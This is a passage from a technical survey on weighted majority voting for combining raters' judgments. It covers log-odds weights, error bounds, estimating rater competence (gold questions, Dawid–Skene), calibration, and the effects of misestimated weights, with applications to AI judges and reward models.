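In these examples, weighting gains between 0 and 11 percentage points of accuracy over simple majority, but never more than three over the better of the two simple rules. Even a gain that small is worth having when accuracy is already high. In the sixth row, weighting cuts the error rate from 5.7% to 2.8%. In the last row, adding six raters with competence 0.6 and weighting the votes improves on the best rater alone by only 0.1 percentage points. If the developer instead counts all seven votes equally, accuracy falls more than ten points below the best rater's.

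Measurements on AI raters show gains of a similar size. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, compared several voting rules on two benchmarks made up of pairs of outputs with known answers. Li estimated the weights on half of the pairs, tested them on the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. On JudgeBench, with 38 raters and 350 pairs, simple majority was right 70.4% of the time and log-odds weights 73.9%. On RewardBench, with 104 raters, most of them reward models, the figures were 90.2% and 93.6%. Weighting raters in proportion to their accuracy achieved only 70.7% and 91.0%, because such weights differ too little between strong and weak raters. A rater with an accuracy of 0.9 gets only one and a half times the weight of a rater at 0.6, and a rater who guesses at random gets more than half the weight of the best rater.

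In the same experiments, keeping only the three most accurate raters raised accuracy further, to 80.3% and 95.7%. If competences were known and errors were independent, dropping the weaker raters could not improve on the best rule, which already gives their votes the right weight. At least one of these conditions must therefore have failed. Shared errors are a likely cause, since dozens of similar models can outvote a few good ones if the rule treats their agreement as independent evidence.

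If the winning side leads by S in the weighted vote, the probability that it is right is 1/(1 + e^(−S)). In the five-rater example, the two strong raters lead the three weak ones by 3.18, which gives a probability of 0.96, while a unanimous panel gives 0.996. Li also found that probabilities calculated this way on JudgeBench were badly overconfident, as one would expect if many of the votes duplicated one another.

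A theorem in *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) seems to justify using any weights that rise with competence if a developer doesn't trust the exact formula. Weights increase the expected margin in favour of the correct answer, compared with equal weights, if they are bounded, average 1, never fall as competence rises and differ between at least some of the raters. This is because the increase is proportional to the covariance between weight and competence, which is positive.

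However, giving better raters more weight can raise the expected margin and still lower accuracy, because it can also make the margin more variable. In large groups, accuracy depends on the ratio of the margin's mean to its standard deviation. For competences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, moving all the weight to the best rater raises the expected margin from 1.4 to 1.8 but increases its standard deviation from 1.52 to 2.4. The ratio falls from 0.92 to 0.75, and accuracy falls from 0.826 to 0.800.

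### The committee potential

Working out a large panel's exact accuracy means adding up a huge number of voting patterns. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, found a single number that indicates roughly how accurate the best rule will be. They call it the committee potential:

Φ = Σ (pᵢ − 1/2) × log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

A rater's contribution is their edge over chance (competence minus one half) multiplied by their log-odds weight. It is 0.04 at a competence of 0.6, 0.17 at 0.7, 0.42 at 0.8, 0.88 at 0.9 and 2.25 at 0.99. By this measure, one rater at 0.9 is worth about 22 raters at 0.6. Six raters at 0.6 can outvote that rater on a given item, but only if all six agree, and they very rarely all agree on the right answer. Close to one half, the contribution is about four times the square of the edge, so it takes four times as many raters with half the edge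 to contribute the same amount.

Berend and Kontorovich proved that the probability of error under log-odds weights lies between two functions of Φ:

3 / (4 × [1 + exp(2Φ + 4√Φ)]) ≤ P(error) ≤ exp(−Φ/2).

The upper bound has a short proof. The rule fails when the raters who are right hold no more than half of the total weight. Their expected weight exceeds half the total by Φ, so the rule fails only if their actual weight falls short of its mean by at least Φ. For any positive number t, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of this by exp(−tΦ) times the expected value of exp(t × shortfall). Because the raters' errors are independent, that expected value is a product of one factor per rater. By an inequality due to Kearns and Saul, each factor is at most exp(t²/2 × that rater's contribution to Φ). The probability of error is therefore at most exp(t²Φ/2 − tΦ), which is smallest at t =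 1, where it equals exp(−Φ/2).

Hoeffding's more familiar inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent terms can stray from its mean, would not suffice here. It accounts for the size of each weight but not for how rarely an excellent rater errs. If one rater's weight is far larger than all the others, Hoeffding's bound on the error never falls below about 0.61, even if that rater errs only once in a million items.

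For a small panel the two bounds are too loose to predict accuracy. A panel with competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 has Φ = 1.88, which puts its error rate between 0.00007 and 0.39, and the true value is 0.073. Li gives another upper bound, half the product of 2√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) over all raters, which is 0.17 here. Berend and Kontorovich left open whether any function of Φ alone can give the error to within a constant factor.

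The potential is more useful for large panels, because the two bounds together imply that the error tends to 0 if and only if Φ grows without limit. In the earlier example, the developer's i-th recruit has competence 1/2 + 1/(4√i), and the accuracy of a simple majority never gets much beyond 0.84. But the potential grows without limit, roughly as (log n)/4, so with log-odds weights the accuracy of the same raters approaches 1. It does so very slowly, and a normal approximation gives about 0.91 for the first thousand raters. If the edges shrank faster, say as 1/(2(i + 1)), the potential would stay bounded, and no way of counting the votes would bring the panel close to certainty.

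Li's paper also contains a theorem on how the advantage of weighting depends on the spread of competence. Suppose there are K raters whose competences 1/2 + δᵢ are all close to one half. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of any weighted vote by exp(−E), where

E = (Σ 2δᵢwᵢ)² / (2Σwᵢ²).

For simple majority, E is 2K times the square of the average δ. For log-odds weights, which are close to 4δᵢ when δᵢ is small, E is about 2 times the sum of the δᵢ². The difference is

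2K × (variance of the raters' competences),

plus terms of order δ⁴. Equal raters therefore gain nothing from weighting. The gain in the exponent grows in proportion to both the size of the panel and the variance of competence.

With 100 raters, half at 0.55 and half at 0.65, the variance in competence is 0.0025, so weighting raises the exponent by 0.5, from 2 to 2.5. This lowers the bound on the error from 0.135 to 0.082. By a normal approximation, weighting halves the error itself, from about 2% to 1%.

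The theorem compares two upper bounds, though, and that comparison can mislead when raters' competence is far from one half. With one rater at 0.99 and ten at 0.7, Hoeffding's exponent is 1.13 for simple majority and 1.10 for log-odds weights, even though the weighted rule is more accurate. Berend and Kontorovich looked for a different inequality because of this weakness.

### Unequal prior odds and unequal costs

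Assuming even prior odds is harmless when a developer shows two outputs in random order, because neither position is more likely to hold the better one. The assumption fails for questions such as "is this response harmful?", where one answer is far more common than the other. Nitzan and Paroush showed that the raters' weights stay the same in such cases, and the developer only has to add two constants to the weighted sum: the log of the prior odds, and the log of the ratio between the stakes when each answer is correct.

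Suppose 10% of responses are harmful, and three raters, each correct with probability 0.7 and so given a weight of 0.85, vote on one response. The prior adds log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 to the score for "harmful", and the response is flagged if the total is above zero. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, only a unanimous vote, worth 2.54, outweighs the prior. If the developer considers missing a harmful response 20 times as bad as a false alarm, log 20 = 3.00 is added to the prior, giving +0.80 before any votes are counted. A simple majority then decides, because one vote for "harmful" against two gives a total of −0.05. If a miss is 25 times as bad, one vote is enough to flag the response.

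If the constants together outweigh the whole panel, no vote can change the decision. For example, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the prior probability that a response is harmless is 0.95, the log of the prior odds is 2.94, which exceeds the combined weight of 2.54 for three raters with competence 0.7. In that case, the developer should either find better raters or use none.

### More than two options

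Some rating tasks ask for the best of several outputs. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weight for K options when errors are independent:

w = log((K − 1) × p/(1 − p)).

The developer again adds up the weights behind each option and picks the option with the largest sum. With K = 2, the formula is the ordinary log-odds weight. With four options, a rater who guesses at random is right 25% of the time and gets a weight of 0. A rater who is right only 40% of the time gets a weight of 0.69, so their vote is still useful.

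Extra options also narrow the gap between strong and weak raters. At K = 4, a rater at 0.9 has a weight of 3.30 and one at 0.6 has 1.50, a ratio of 2.2 instead of the 5.4 at K = 2. Wrong votes are now spread over three options, so when two mediocre raters agree, they are more likely to be right. The formula relies on this spread. Ai and colleagues shuffle the option labels, which makes each wrong label equally likely for any single rater. But if one wrong output is especially attractive, several raters will choose it, and their agreement will count for much more than it should.

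### Raters below one half

A rater who is right less than half the time on a two-way comparison gets a negative weight, so the rule counts that rater's vote for the other side. This is correct in principle, because someone who is right 30% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 70% of the time if the developer reverses every vote. Agreement that includes such a rater can be evidence against the answer. In *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) give an example in which two raters are right 80% of the time and a third is always wrong, so any answer all three agree on is false.

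Negative weights are dangerous in practice because the developer has to estimate competence, and a small error near one half changes the sign. A rater whose true competence is 0.55 will get four or fewer of ten gold questions right about 26% of the time. A developer who took that score at face value would reverse the votes of someone who is right more often than not. A rater's competence may also be below one half on the kind of item used for the test, such as confident but false answers, but above it on other items. If the supposed errors are really differences in values, a negative weight counts every vote a dissenter casts as support for the view the dissenter rejects.

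Li proves that raters with competence below one half improve the best rule, but still advises filtering out those who are reliably below chance. Ignoring such a rater usually makes little difference. A rater at 0.45 would add only 0.01 to the committee potential, a quarter of what a rater at 0.6 adds. A rater at 0.3 would add as much as four raters at 0.6, so reversing that rater's votes could be worthwhile, but only if the developer has tested the rater on enough items to rule out bad luck, and only for the kind of task tested.

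## Estimating how competent each rater is

Log-odds weights depend on each rater's competence, which nobody can observe directly. A developer has to estimate it by checking the rater's record against known answers, the other raters' votes, or outcomes that become known later.

### Gold questions

The most direct method is to mix gold questions, which have known answers, into a rater's work and count how many the rater gets right. A rater who gets c of n right has an estimated competence of c/n, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rater's true competence. For a rater with competence 0.7, the standard error is 0.145 with ten gold questions and 0.05 with 84. On ten questions each, a rater with competence 0.6 will outscore one with competence 0.7 about a quarter of the time.

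A perfect score also implies an infinite weight. Li avoids this by treating every competence as equally likely before the test, which gives the weight log((c + 1)/(n − c + 1)). A rater who scores ten out of ten then gets a weight of 2.40, one who scores eight out of ten gets 1.10 instead of the unadjusted 1.39, and one with no record gets 0. Li counts a rater as reliably below chance, and so worth removing, only if the score is more than two standard errors below one half. A score of two out of ten meets that criterion, but three out of ten does not.

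Gold questions give misleading estimates when they are easier than the real work, a constant risk because items with undisputed answers are often easy. A rater who gets 95% of them right but only 65% of the live items would receive a weight of 2.94 instead of 0.62. Adding more easy questions will not distinguish two raters who both get 95% of them right, even if one is right on 90% of hard items and the other on 60%. The method also fails if raters can recognise the gold questions and take more care over them.

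A simpler check needs no known answers. The rater compares the same two outputs twice, in opposite orders. If the rater picks a different output the second time, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so a rater who is consistent on a share s of pairs can have a competence of at most (1 + s)/2. On JudgeBench, Li gives consistency rates from 40% for a small model called JudgeLM-7B to 85% for OpenAI's o1-preview, which cap their competences at 0.70 and 0.925. Reward models were consistent 99–100% of the time, but their competence could still be low, because a rater can be wrong both times.

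### Agreement with other raters

Agreement between raters reveals something about their competence even when nobody knows the answers. If two raters make independent errors on two-way comparisons, they agree with probability A = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Rearranging gives

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

With three raters there are three such equations and three unknowns, so

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1)/(2A₂₃ − 1).

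Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and rater 1's competence, p₁, is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for rater 2 and 0.7 for rater 3.

But the square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. Competences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement, with every answer reversed. The developer has to rule this out by assuming the pool is mostly competent.

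The formula depends just as much on the raters being independent. Suppose rater 1 is right 90% of the time, while raters 2 and 3 are each right 70% of the time and always give the same answer. The formula then estimates rater 1's competence at 0.66 and that of the other two at 1.00. Raters 2 and 3 get inflated estimates because they agree even when they are wrong, and rater 1, the best of the three, gets a lower estimate for disagreeing with them.

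In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an algorithm that works for any number of raters, including those who have judged only some of the items. In the version for two options and one competence per rater, it has four steps:

1. Start with a guess at each rater's competence, such as how often the rater agrees with the majority.
2. Use these competences as log-odds weights to work out, for each item, the probability that each answer is correct.
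3. Set each rater's new competence to the average probability that the rater's answers were correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

This is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with missing data, which here are the correct answers. In the full Dawid–Skene model, each rater has a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the rater gives each possible answer for each correct answer. The model can therefore represent a rater who favours one option.

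*Beyond Condorcet* (Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues, 2011) applied the two-option version to past voting records, such as those of a committee that votes repeatedly on interest rates. In the paper's example, five raters with competences of 0.46, 0.54, 0.92, 0.20 and 0.92 vote on ten items for which the correct answer is always "yes", and a simple majority gets six right.

On the fourth item, only raters 3 and 5 say "yes". The raters' agreement with the majority gives starting weights of 0.85, 1.39, 1.39, 0 and 0.41, so the weights for "yes" sum to 1.79 and those for "no" to 2.23. This makes the probability of "yes" 0.39. Rater 5 said "yes" to all ten items, so this rater's new estimated competence is the average probability of "yes", which is 0.69, up from 0.60. Rater 4's estimate falls to 0.41, and from then on a "no" from rater 4 counts slightly in favour of "yes". In the second round,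 the probability of "yes" on the fourth item rises to 0.73. The table shows three rounds of the calculation.

| Rater | True competence | Starting guess | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
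| Items right | | 6 | 6 | 9 | 10 |

Baharad and colleagues stop at similar values and get all ten items right. Further rounds would push rater 5's estimated competence to 1 and the weight to infinity, but ten items are too few to justify that much confidence. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each rater's record, as Li does with gold questions, would prevent this.

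They also ran simulations with competences spread evenly between 0 and 1, assuming only that a unanimous vote was more likely right than wrong. Simple majority was right about 69% of the time. With large panels and 100 items on record, weighting raters by their agreement with the majority was right about 90% of the time, and the full algorithm 94%. Most of the algorithm's errors came from runs that settled on the mirror-image solution and got every item wrong. Real panels probably vary much less in competence, so they have less to gain from these methods.

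Li's results for AI judges and reward models are more modest. On JudgeBench, Dawid–Skene was right 70.9% of the time, half a percentage point more than simple majority and three points less than log-odds weights estimated from known answers. On RewardBench, it was right 92.7% of the time, 2.5 points more than simple majority and 0.9 points less than those weights. Correlated errors are a likely reason for the shortfall.

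### Raters who assess other raters

Instead of comparing everyone with everyone, a developer could appoint an assessor to set the weights, as a senior reviewer might at an academic conference. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, studied an assessor who has a competence q and never learns the correct answers. The assessor takes the rate at which a rater agrees with them as that rater's competence:

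estimate = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = 1/2 + (2q − 1)(p − 1/2).

An assessor who is right with probability 0.6 therefore sees only a fifth of each rater's edge over chance, but the resulting weights can still work nearly as well as the best ones. If five raters are right with probabilities 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, a simple majority is right with probability 0.82, the best rule with probability 0.90, and a vote using the assessor's weights with probability 0.898. All the edges shrink by the same factor, so the weights keep the right order and roughly the right ratios, and the pooled judgment depends only on those ratios.

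Abramowitz and Mattei also proved that averaging several assessors' log-odds weights gives the best weights if the geometric mean of their estimated odds equals the true odds. A rater who is right with probability 0.8 has odds of 4, and the condition holds if one assessor estimates odds of 2 and another estimates 8. These errors cancel because they go in opposite directions. But assessors who rely on agreement, and are themselves fallible but better than chance, all estimate a competent rater's accuracy as too close to one half, so averaging cannot remove the error.

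This may explain why assessors beyond the first add so little in the sequel, *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025). With five raters whose competences are spread evenly between one half and 1, adding one assessor raised accuracy from 0.897 to 0.936, and adding ten raised it to only 0.937. If one of the five has to serve as the assessor, the other four reach 0.913, still better than a majority of all five. But when competences are spread evenly over a range that extends below one half, giving up a rater for an assessor lowers accuracy, because an assessor below one half gives good raters negative weights and bad raters positive ones. The simulations also assume that the assessor knows each agreement rate exactly, whereas a real assessor would have to estimate it from a limited number of items.

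### Confidence and abstention

Raters may know something about their own reliability. In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, Karge (2026) proved a jury theorem for raters who learn how good they are and abstain if they are not confident enough. Each rater has a fixed competence and first does practice tasks, learning after each one whether their answer was right. The rater then calculates the probability that their competence exceeds one half, and votes on the final task only if this probability is above a threshold. A rater who starts with no opinion about their competence and gets three answers right and two wrong is 66% confident that it exceeds one half, which is enough to vote at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

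One of Karge's simulations has 50 raters, half with a competence of 0.75 and half with 0.35, and 19 practice tasks. At a threshold of 0.5, a rater votes only after getting at least ten tasks right, which about 99% of the stronger raters and 9% of the weaker ones do. Restricting the vote to these raters raises the majority's accuracy from about 0.78 to above 0.99, by a normal approximation. A threshold of 0.98 would be too strict, since even a rater who got 14 right would abstain.

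The theorem guarantees an accuracy of at least

1 − exp(−M² / (2Σ[(T − 1)(2pᵢ − 1)² + 4])),

where M is the expected margin for the correct answer and T − 1 is the number of practice tasks. In the simulation M is about 11.7, and the guarantee is only 0.17. It would take nearly 800 raters in the same proportions to guarantee 0.95. Karge also proved that accuracy tends to 1 as the group grows, if average competence stays a fixed distance above one half and every competent rater's chance of voting stays above some fixed minimum. Both results assume independent errors. The practice tasks are also gold questions under another name, so they fail in the same ways.

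Karge's raters assess their general ability, but confidence in a particular answer can be more useful. Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time on half the items and 60% on the rest, and can tell which are which. A single weight for all items would be 1.10. If the rater reported their confidence in each answer, the developer could use 2.20 on the first half and 0.41 on the second. This works only if the rater's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If those answers are right only 70% of the time, their weight is 2.20 when it should be 0.85. Li cites evidence that AI judges are often overconfident in this way.

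### Learning weights from outcomes

Sometimes the correct answer becomes known after the vote, for instance when someone runs the code. The developer can then update each rater's record and adjust the weights over time. Older online-learning methods are designed to do as well as the best single expert. In *Online Mixture of Experts*, Liu and Etesami (2025) instead aimed to match the best committee or the best set of weights.

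In one weighted method, several language models answer each question and a scoring function marks every answer. The algorithm tracks each model's average score, adds a margin for uncertainty that shrinks with more evidence, and calculates the best voting weights as if those optimistic scores were true. After T rounds with N models, its total shortfall against the best weights grows no faster than √(NT log T), so the average shortfall per round tends to zero.

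With nine models answering grade-school mathematics problems, the learned weights reached an accuracy of 0.927, the best possible with those models, while a general-purpose search algorithm reached 0.604. With five models answering yes-or-no reading questions, the learned weights reached 0.735, against 0.694 for the baseline. These baselines are rather weak. Every model receives a score in every round, so the developer could count each model's right answers and calculate log-odds weights from the counts. A comparison with those weights would have been more informative. The method also has to consider every pattern of right and wrong votes, and there are 512 patterns with nine models and over a million with 20.

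### Reliability inside reward learning

Reward learning can estimate competence and output quality together. An early example is CrowdBT, which Xi Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013. It gives rater k a probability ηₖ of reporting the preference that the Bradley–Terry model generates, and assumes that the rater otherwise reports the opposite:

P(k prefers A to B) = ηₖσ(g) + (1 − ηₖ)σ(−g),

where g is the score gap and σ(x) is the Bradley–Terry probability for a gap of x. The reliability parameter β in the survey by Liu and colleagues works differently, because it gives a probability of σ(βₖg). At a gap of 2, a rater with η = 0.8 and one with β = 0.5 both choose the better output about 73% of the time. At a gap of 6, the first does so 80% of the time and the second 95%. CrowdBT therefore suits a careless rater, who makes mistakes even on obvious comparisons, and β suits a rater who struggles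 with close ones.

Both models have the mirror-image problem, since reversing all the scores and all the raters fits the data equally well. In the β model, doubling every β and halving every score also leaves the fit unchanged, so the developer has to set the scale.

Crowd-PrefRL (2024) first estimates raters' reliability from their patterns of agreement, then pools their preferences and trains a reward model on the result. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) similarly uses Dawid–Skene to estimate a confusion matrix for each rater. It chooses the most probable preference for each comparison and drops the comparisons it classes as ties. It also averages the diagonal of each rater's matrix into one reliability score. If ties count as a third category, a rater who always identifies the better output but never reports a tie scores only 0.67.

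The paper's claim that its scores do not penalise raters for judging ambiguous comparisons seems too strong. When the algorithm gives two answers a probability of one half each, step 3 credits the rater with half a right answer whichever one they chose. If a good rater receives many such items, their score will drift towards 0.5 unless the algorithm identifies the items as ties.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) also learns rewards and worker reliability jointly from comparisons. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) considers experts whose preferences may need reversing, which would mean a negative β in the β model. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies people who compare outputs while using a language model. If each user judges only their own prompts, no two people judge the same item, so Dawid–Skene can't use agreement between raters to estimate their competence.

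Estimates of β can also help decide who should rate what. When the gap is near zero, the information in one comparison is proportional to β², so one answer from a rater with β = 2 gives as much information as four from a rater with β = 1. Liu and colleagues describe a 2026 method that chooses conversations and raters together to learn as much as possible about the reward model. They caution that such methods often rely on local approximations whose quality researchers have not fully studied.

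Background information about raters and comparisons seems to be a poor substitute for a track record. In Li's tests on six preference datasets, signals such as English proficiency, fatigue and the number of reviews barely helped to predict preferences. Li measured the predictions by log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the observed answer). A constant guess of 50% scores 0.693. In four datasets the best signal changed the loss by no more than 0.0002, and in the other two weighting made predictions worse.

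### The calibration experiments

Li's main claim is that developers should keep weak AI judges and calibrate the pooled result. Li fitted a three-parameter curve to correct over- or underconfidence in the pooled probability, using the same half of the pairs that supplied the weights.

Before calibration, the full panel of 38 judges had a log loss of 1.22 on JudgeBench, worse than a constant guess of 50%, while the three most accurate judges had a loss of 0.50. After calibration, the full panel's loss fell to 0.016, compared with 0.019 for the top five judges and 0.0185 for a panel of the best judge from each of nine model families. On the harder RewardBench 2, the full panel's loss was 0.006 and the top five's was 0.013. On RewardBench, the full panel needed 75 labelled pairs to reach a loss of 0.01, while the top five needed more than 300.

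These losses are suspiciously low. A loss of 0.016 means giving the correct answer a typical probability of about 98%, on a benchmark where the weighted vote is right only 74% of the time. Calibrating the simple vote share raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%, although the calibration curve's only input is the share of votes for one option. If either option could be correct, some items with the same vote share would have different correct answers, and no curve could classify them all correctly.

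The most likely explanation is that nearly all the correct answers in the data had the same label, so a curve that always chose that label would be right without any information from the judges. Li reports that more flexible methods reached a loss of 0.001, the lowest the setup allows, and attributes this to memorising the calibration pairs. But memorisation would normally worsen results on other pairs, whereas a constant label would make them perfect.

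The calibrated results are therefore weak evidence for keeping every judge. The same problem may affect Li's finding that a correction fitted on easy items transfers only partly to hard ones, although that finding otherwise fits the worry about easy gold questions. The theoretical argument for keeping every judge still holds, because an extra judge cannot raise the expected log loss if the developer knows exactly how likely each answer is after every pattern of votes. With limited data, though, the developer must estimate those probabilities, and the smaller panels did better before calibration.

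### Why one number per rater is too coarse

Most of these methods give each rater a single competence. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time about code and 60% about medicine, and another has the opposite strengths. If half the items come from each subject, both raters average 75% and receive the same weight. The developer then has to toss a coin whenever they disagree, and overall accuracy is 75%. Following the specialist in each subject would raise it to 90%.

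A single competence score averages a rater's accuracy across topics, and more gold questions would only make that average more precise. Dawid–Skene can make the problem worse. On a panel of many programmers and one doctor, the doctor will often disagree with the majority about medicine, and may therefore lose weight on the questions where the others need correcting. Liu and Etesami ran separate experiments for different kinds of question, but they acknowledge that their algorithms do not use context within a task.

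Separate estimates for each subject need more data. Forty gold questions spread over eight subjects leave five for each, too few to trust on their own. A common compromise is to pull each subject's score towards the rater's overall competence p̄:

estimate = (c + kp̄)/(n + k),

where c is the number of right answers out of n in that subject, and k sets how many questions' worth of trust the overall figure gets. With p̄ = 0.75 and k = 10, five out of five gives 0.83 and one out of five gives 0.57. As the rater answers more questions in a subject, the estimate relies more on that subject's own record. The developer still has to choose subjects within which competence is fairly steady. "Medicine" may be too broad for a rater who knows drug doses well but has never read an X-ray.

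## What happens when the weights are wrong

Any estimate of competence will be somewhat off, but a small error often does no harm, because the same groups of raters can still outvote the rest.

### Accuracy is a staircase

*Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how the accuracy of the vote changes with the estimate of one rater's competence when the raters' true competences stay fixed. As the estimate moves, accuracy stays constant over a range of values and then jumps. Accuracy is highest in the range that contains the rater's true competence.

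In the example, four raters have competences of 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6 and make independent errors. Their correct log-odds weights are 1.39, 1.10, 0.85 and 0.41. Any two of the three strongest raters outweigh the other two raters, even in the closest case, where the 0.75 and 0.7 raters have a combined weight of 1.95 against 1.79. The weighted vote therefore always matches the majority verdict of the three strongest raters, which is right with probability 0.845, and the 0.6 rater never changes the result.

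Now suppose the developer has the other three competences right but misjudges the best rater.

| Estimate for the best rater (truly 0.8) | What decides the vote | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.538 | The majority of the other three | 0.765 |
| 0.538 to 0.659 | The 0.75 rater, unless all the others disagree | 0.816 |
| 0.659 to 0.824 | The majority of the three strongest | 0.845 |
| 0.824 to 0.913 | The best rater, unless all the others disagree | 0.839 |
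| Above 0.913 | The best rater alone | 0.800 |

At 0.824, the best and weakest raters together can now outvote the middle two. This corrects the group's decision when only the best and weakest are right (probability 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.036) but makes it wrong when only the middle two are right (0.2 × 0.75 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.042). The probability of a correct decision therefore falls by 0.006.

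Bai and colleagues warn that if a true competence lies at the edge of a step, a tiny error could lower accuracy. But the loss would also be tiny, because at the edge the two opposite patterns of right and wrong votes are equally likely, and accuracy is the same whichever one the rule favours. Accuracy falls much only when an estimate is far enough off to reverse a clear majority of the correct weights.

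Bai and colleagues also suggest that overestimating a rater usually does more damage than underestimating one, because a highly rated person has more influence on the vote. They advise developers to err on the low side. Their example partly supports this. Overrating the best rater by 0.05 lowers accuracy by 0.006, while underrating them by 0.05 has no effect. Underrating the weakest rater also has no effect, since that rater already has no influence, but an estimate above 0.636 lowers accuracy.

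For the middle two raters, small underestimates do more harm than small overestimates. Rating the 0.75 rater at 0.71 lowers accuracy to 0.839, while rating them at 0.79 changes nothing. Only relative weights matter, so underrating a middle rater has the same effect as overrating the best one. A large underestimate can also be the worst mistake. Rating the best rater at 0.53 lowers accuracy by 0.080, while no overestimate of that rater can lower it by more than 0.045.

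### Believed and actual accuracy

A developer with wrong estimates of the raters' competence may also be wrong about the panel's accuracy. Bai and colleagues proved that the accuracy calculated from the estimates equals the accuracy the panel achieves on average if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each rater's expected true competence equals the estimate. This holds however widely the true competences vary.

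Suppose the developer estimates the best rater's competence at 0.8, but the true value is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9. The rule is still a majority of the three strongest raters, which is right with probability 0.805 if the true value is 0.7 and 0.885 if it is 0.9. The average is 0.845, the accuracy the developer expected. Once the weights are fixed, accuracy rises linearly with each rater's true competence, so the expected accuracy here depends only on the average of the best rater's possible competences.

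The proof also requires the true competences to vary independently. If the gold questions happened to be too easy, the developer would overrate everyone at once. Suppose the developer puts three raters at 0.7, but either all three are really at 0.6 or all three are at 0.8, with equal probability. The developer expects an accuracy of 0.784, but the average is (0.648 + 0.896)/2 = 0.772.

*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) contains a similar result for individual decisions. If a rule picks the most probable answer given all the votes, its stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated, so answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. But the rule must use the correct probability for every pattern of votes, which means accounting for any errors the raters share. On JudgeBench, Li found that log-odds weights that treated the AI judges as independent had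 an average calibration error of 26 percentage points.

### The cost of not knowing the true competences

Even unbiased estimates leave the panel less accurate than it would be if the developer knew the true values. A second theorem from Bai and colleagues limits this loss. If each true competence lies within hᵢ of its estimate p̂ᵢ, and A is the accuracy the developer believes the panel has, then

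average loss ≤ (1 − A)/2 × Σ hᵢ/(1 − p̂ᵢ).

If every hᵢ is 0.05, the sum for the four raters is 0.05 × (1/0.2 + 1/0.25 + 1/0.3 + 1/0.4) = 0.742, so the bound is 0.155/2 × 0.742, or about 0.057. A more complicated version of the formula gives 0.050.

The actual loss is much smaller. It is greatest when each competence is equally likely to be 0.05 above or below its estimate, and even then it is only about 0.006, calculated from the 16 combinations. Bai and colleagues also found in simulations that adding raters barely changed the loss, though they tested this with raters who all had an estimated competence of 0.7.

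Ranges this narrow require many gold questions. At a competence of 0.7, it takes 84 questions to bring the standard error down to 0.05, and even then about a third of the estimates would be off by more than 0.05. With ten questions, two standard errors come to 0.29, which is nearly the whole distance from 0.7 to 1, so the bound is almost useless.

### Why raw test scores are not unbiased in this sense

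A rater's raw score on gold questions is an unbiased estimate of competence in the usual statistical sense, because its average over many tests of the same rater equals that rater's true competence. The theorems instead require that, among all raters with the *same score*, the average true competence equals that score.

Raw scores on a short test are poor estimates of competence. On a five-question test, a rater of competence 0.6 gets a perfect score with probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078. If half the pool has a competence of 0.6 and half 0.8, the raters with perfect scores have an average competence of 0.76, but using their raw scores as estimates gives each of them a competence of 1.

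The log-odds formula gives an infinite weight to any rater who gets a perfect score on the items used to estimate competence. On a panel of nine raters who all have a competence of 0.6, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score on five test items is 52%. If exactly one does, that person decides every later item, and accuracy falls from the 0.733 of a simple majority to 0.600. If two do and they disagree on an item, the weighted sum is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Berend and Kontorovich count such cases as errors.

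Admission tests for raters have a similar weakness, because they give each person a weight of either 1 or 0. For *CounterCount* (2026), a study of how AI models count objects in images, candidates had to answer at least eight of ten test questions with an accuracy of 87.5% or more, which allows one mistake in eight. The paper estimates that requiring a perfect score would have turned away about a fifth of excellent annotators. That figure fits people who are right 97% of the time, but the stricter rule would have turned away 57% of those who are right 90% of the time. The rule that allows one mistake still admits about 11% of people who are right 60% of the time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected a preference dataset, removed anyone who failed two or more attention tests during training. Limiting the number of failures instead of the rate is harsher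 on people who take more tests. Someone who passes 95% of them would have about a 26% chance of failing at least two out of 20.

### Linear weights and smoothing

For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich propose the weight p̂ − 1/2. Near one half, this is proportional to the log-odds weight, but it can never exceed 0.5. *Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation* (2023) suggests linear weights for the same reason. Berend and Kontorovich proved that with n raters, the probability of error is at most

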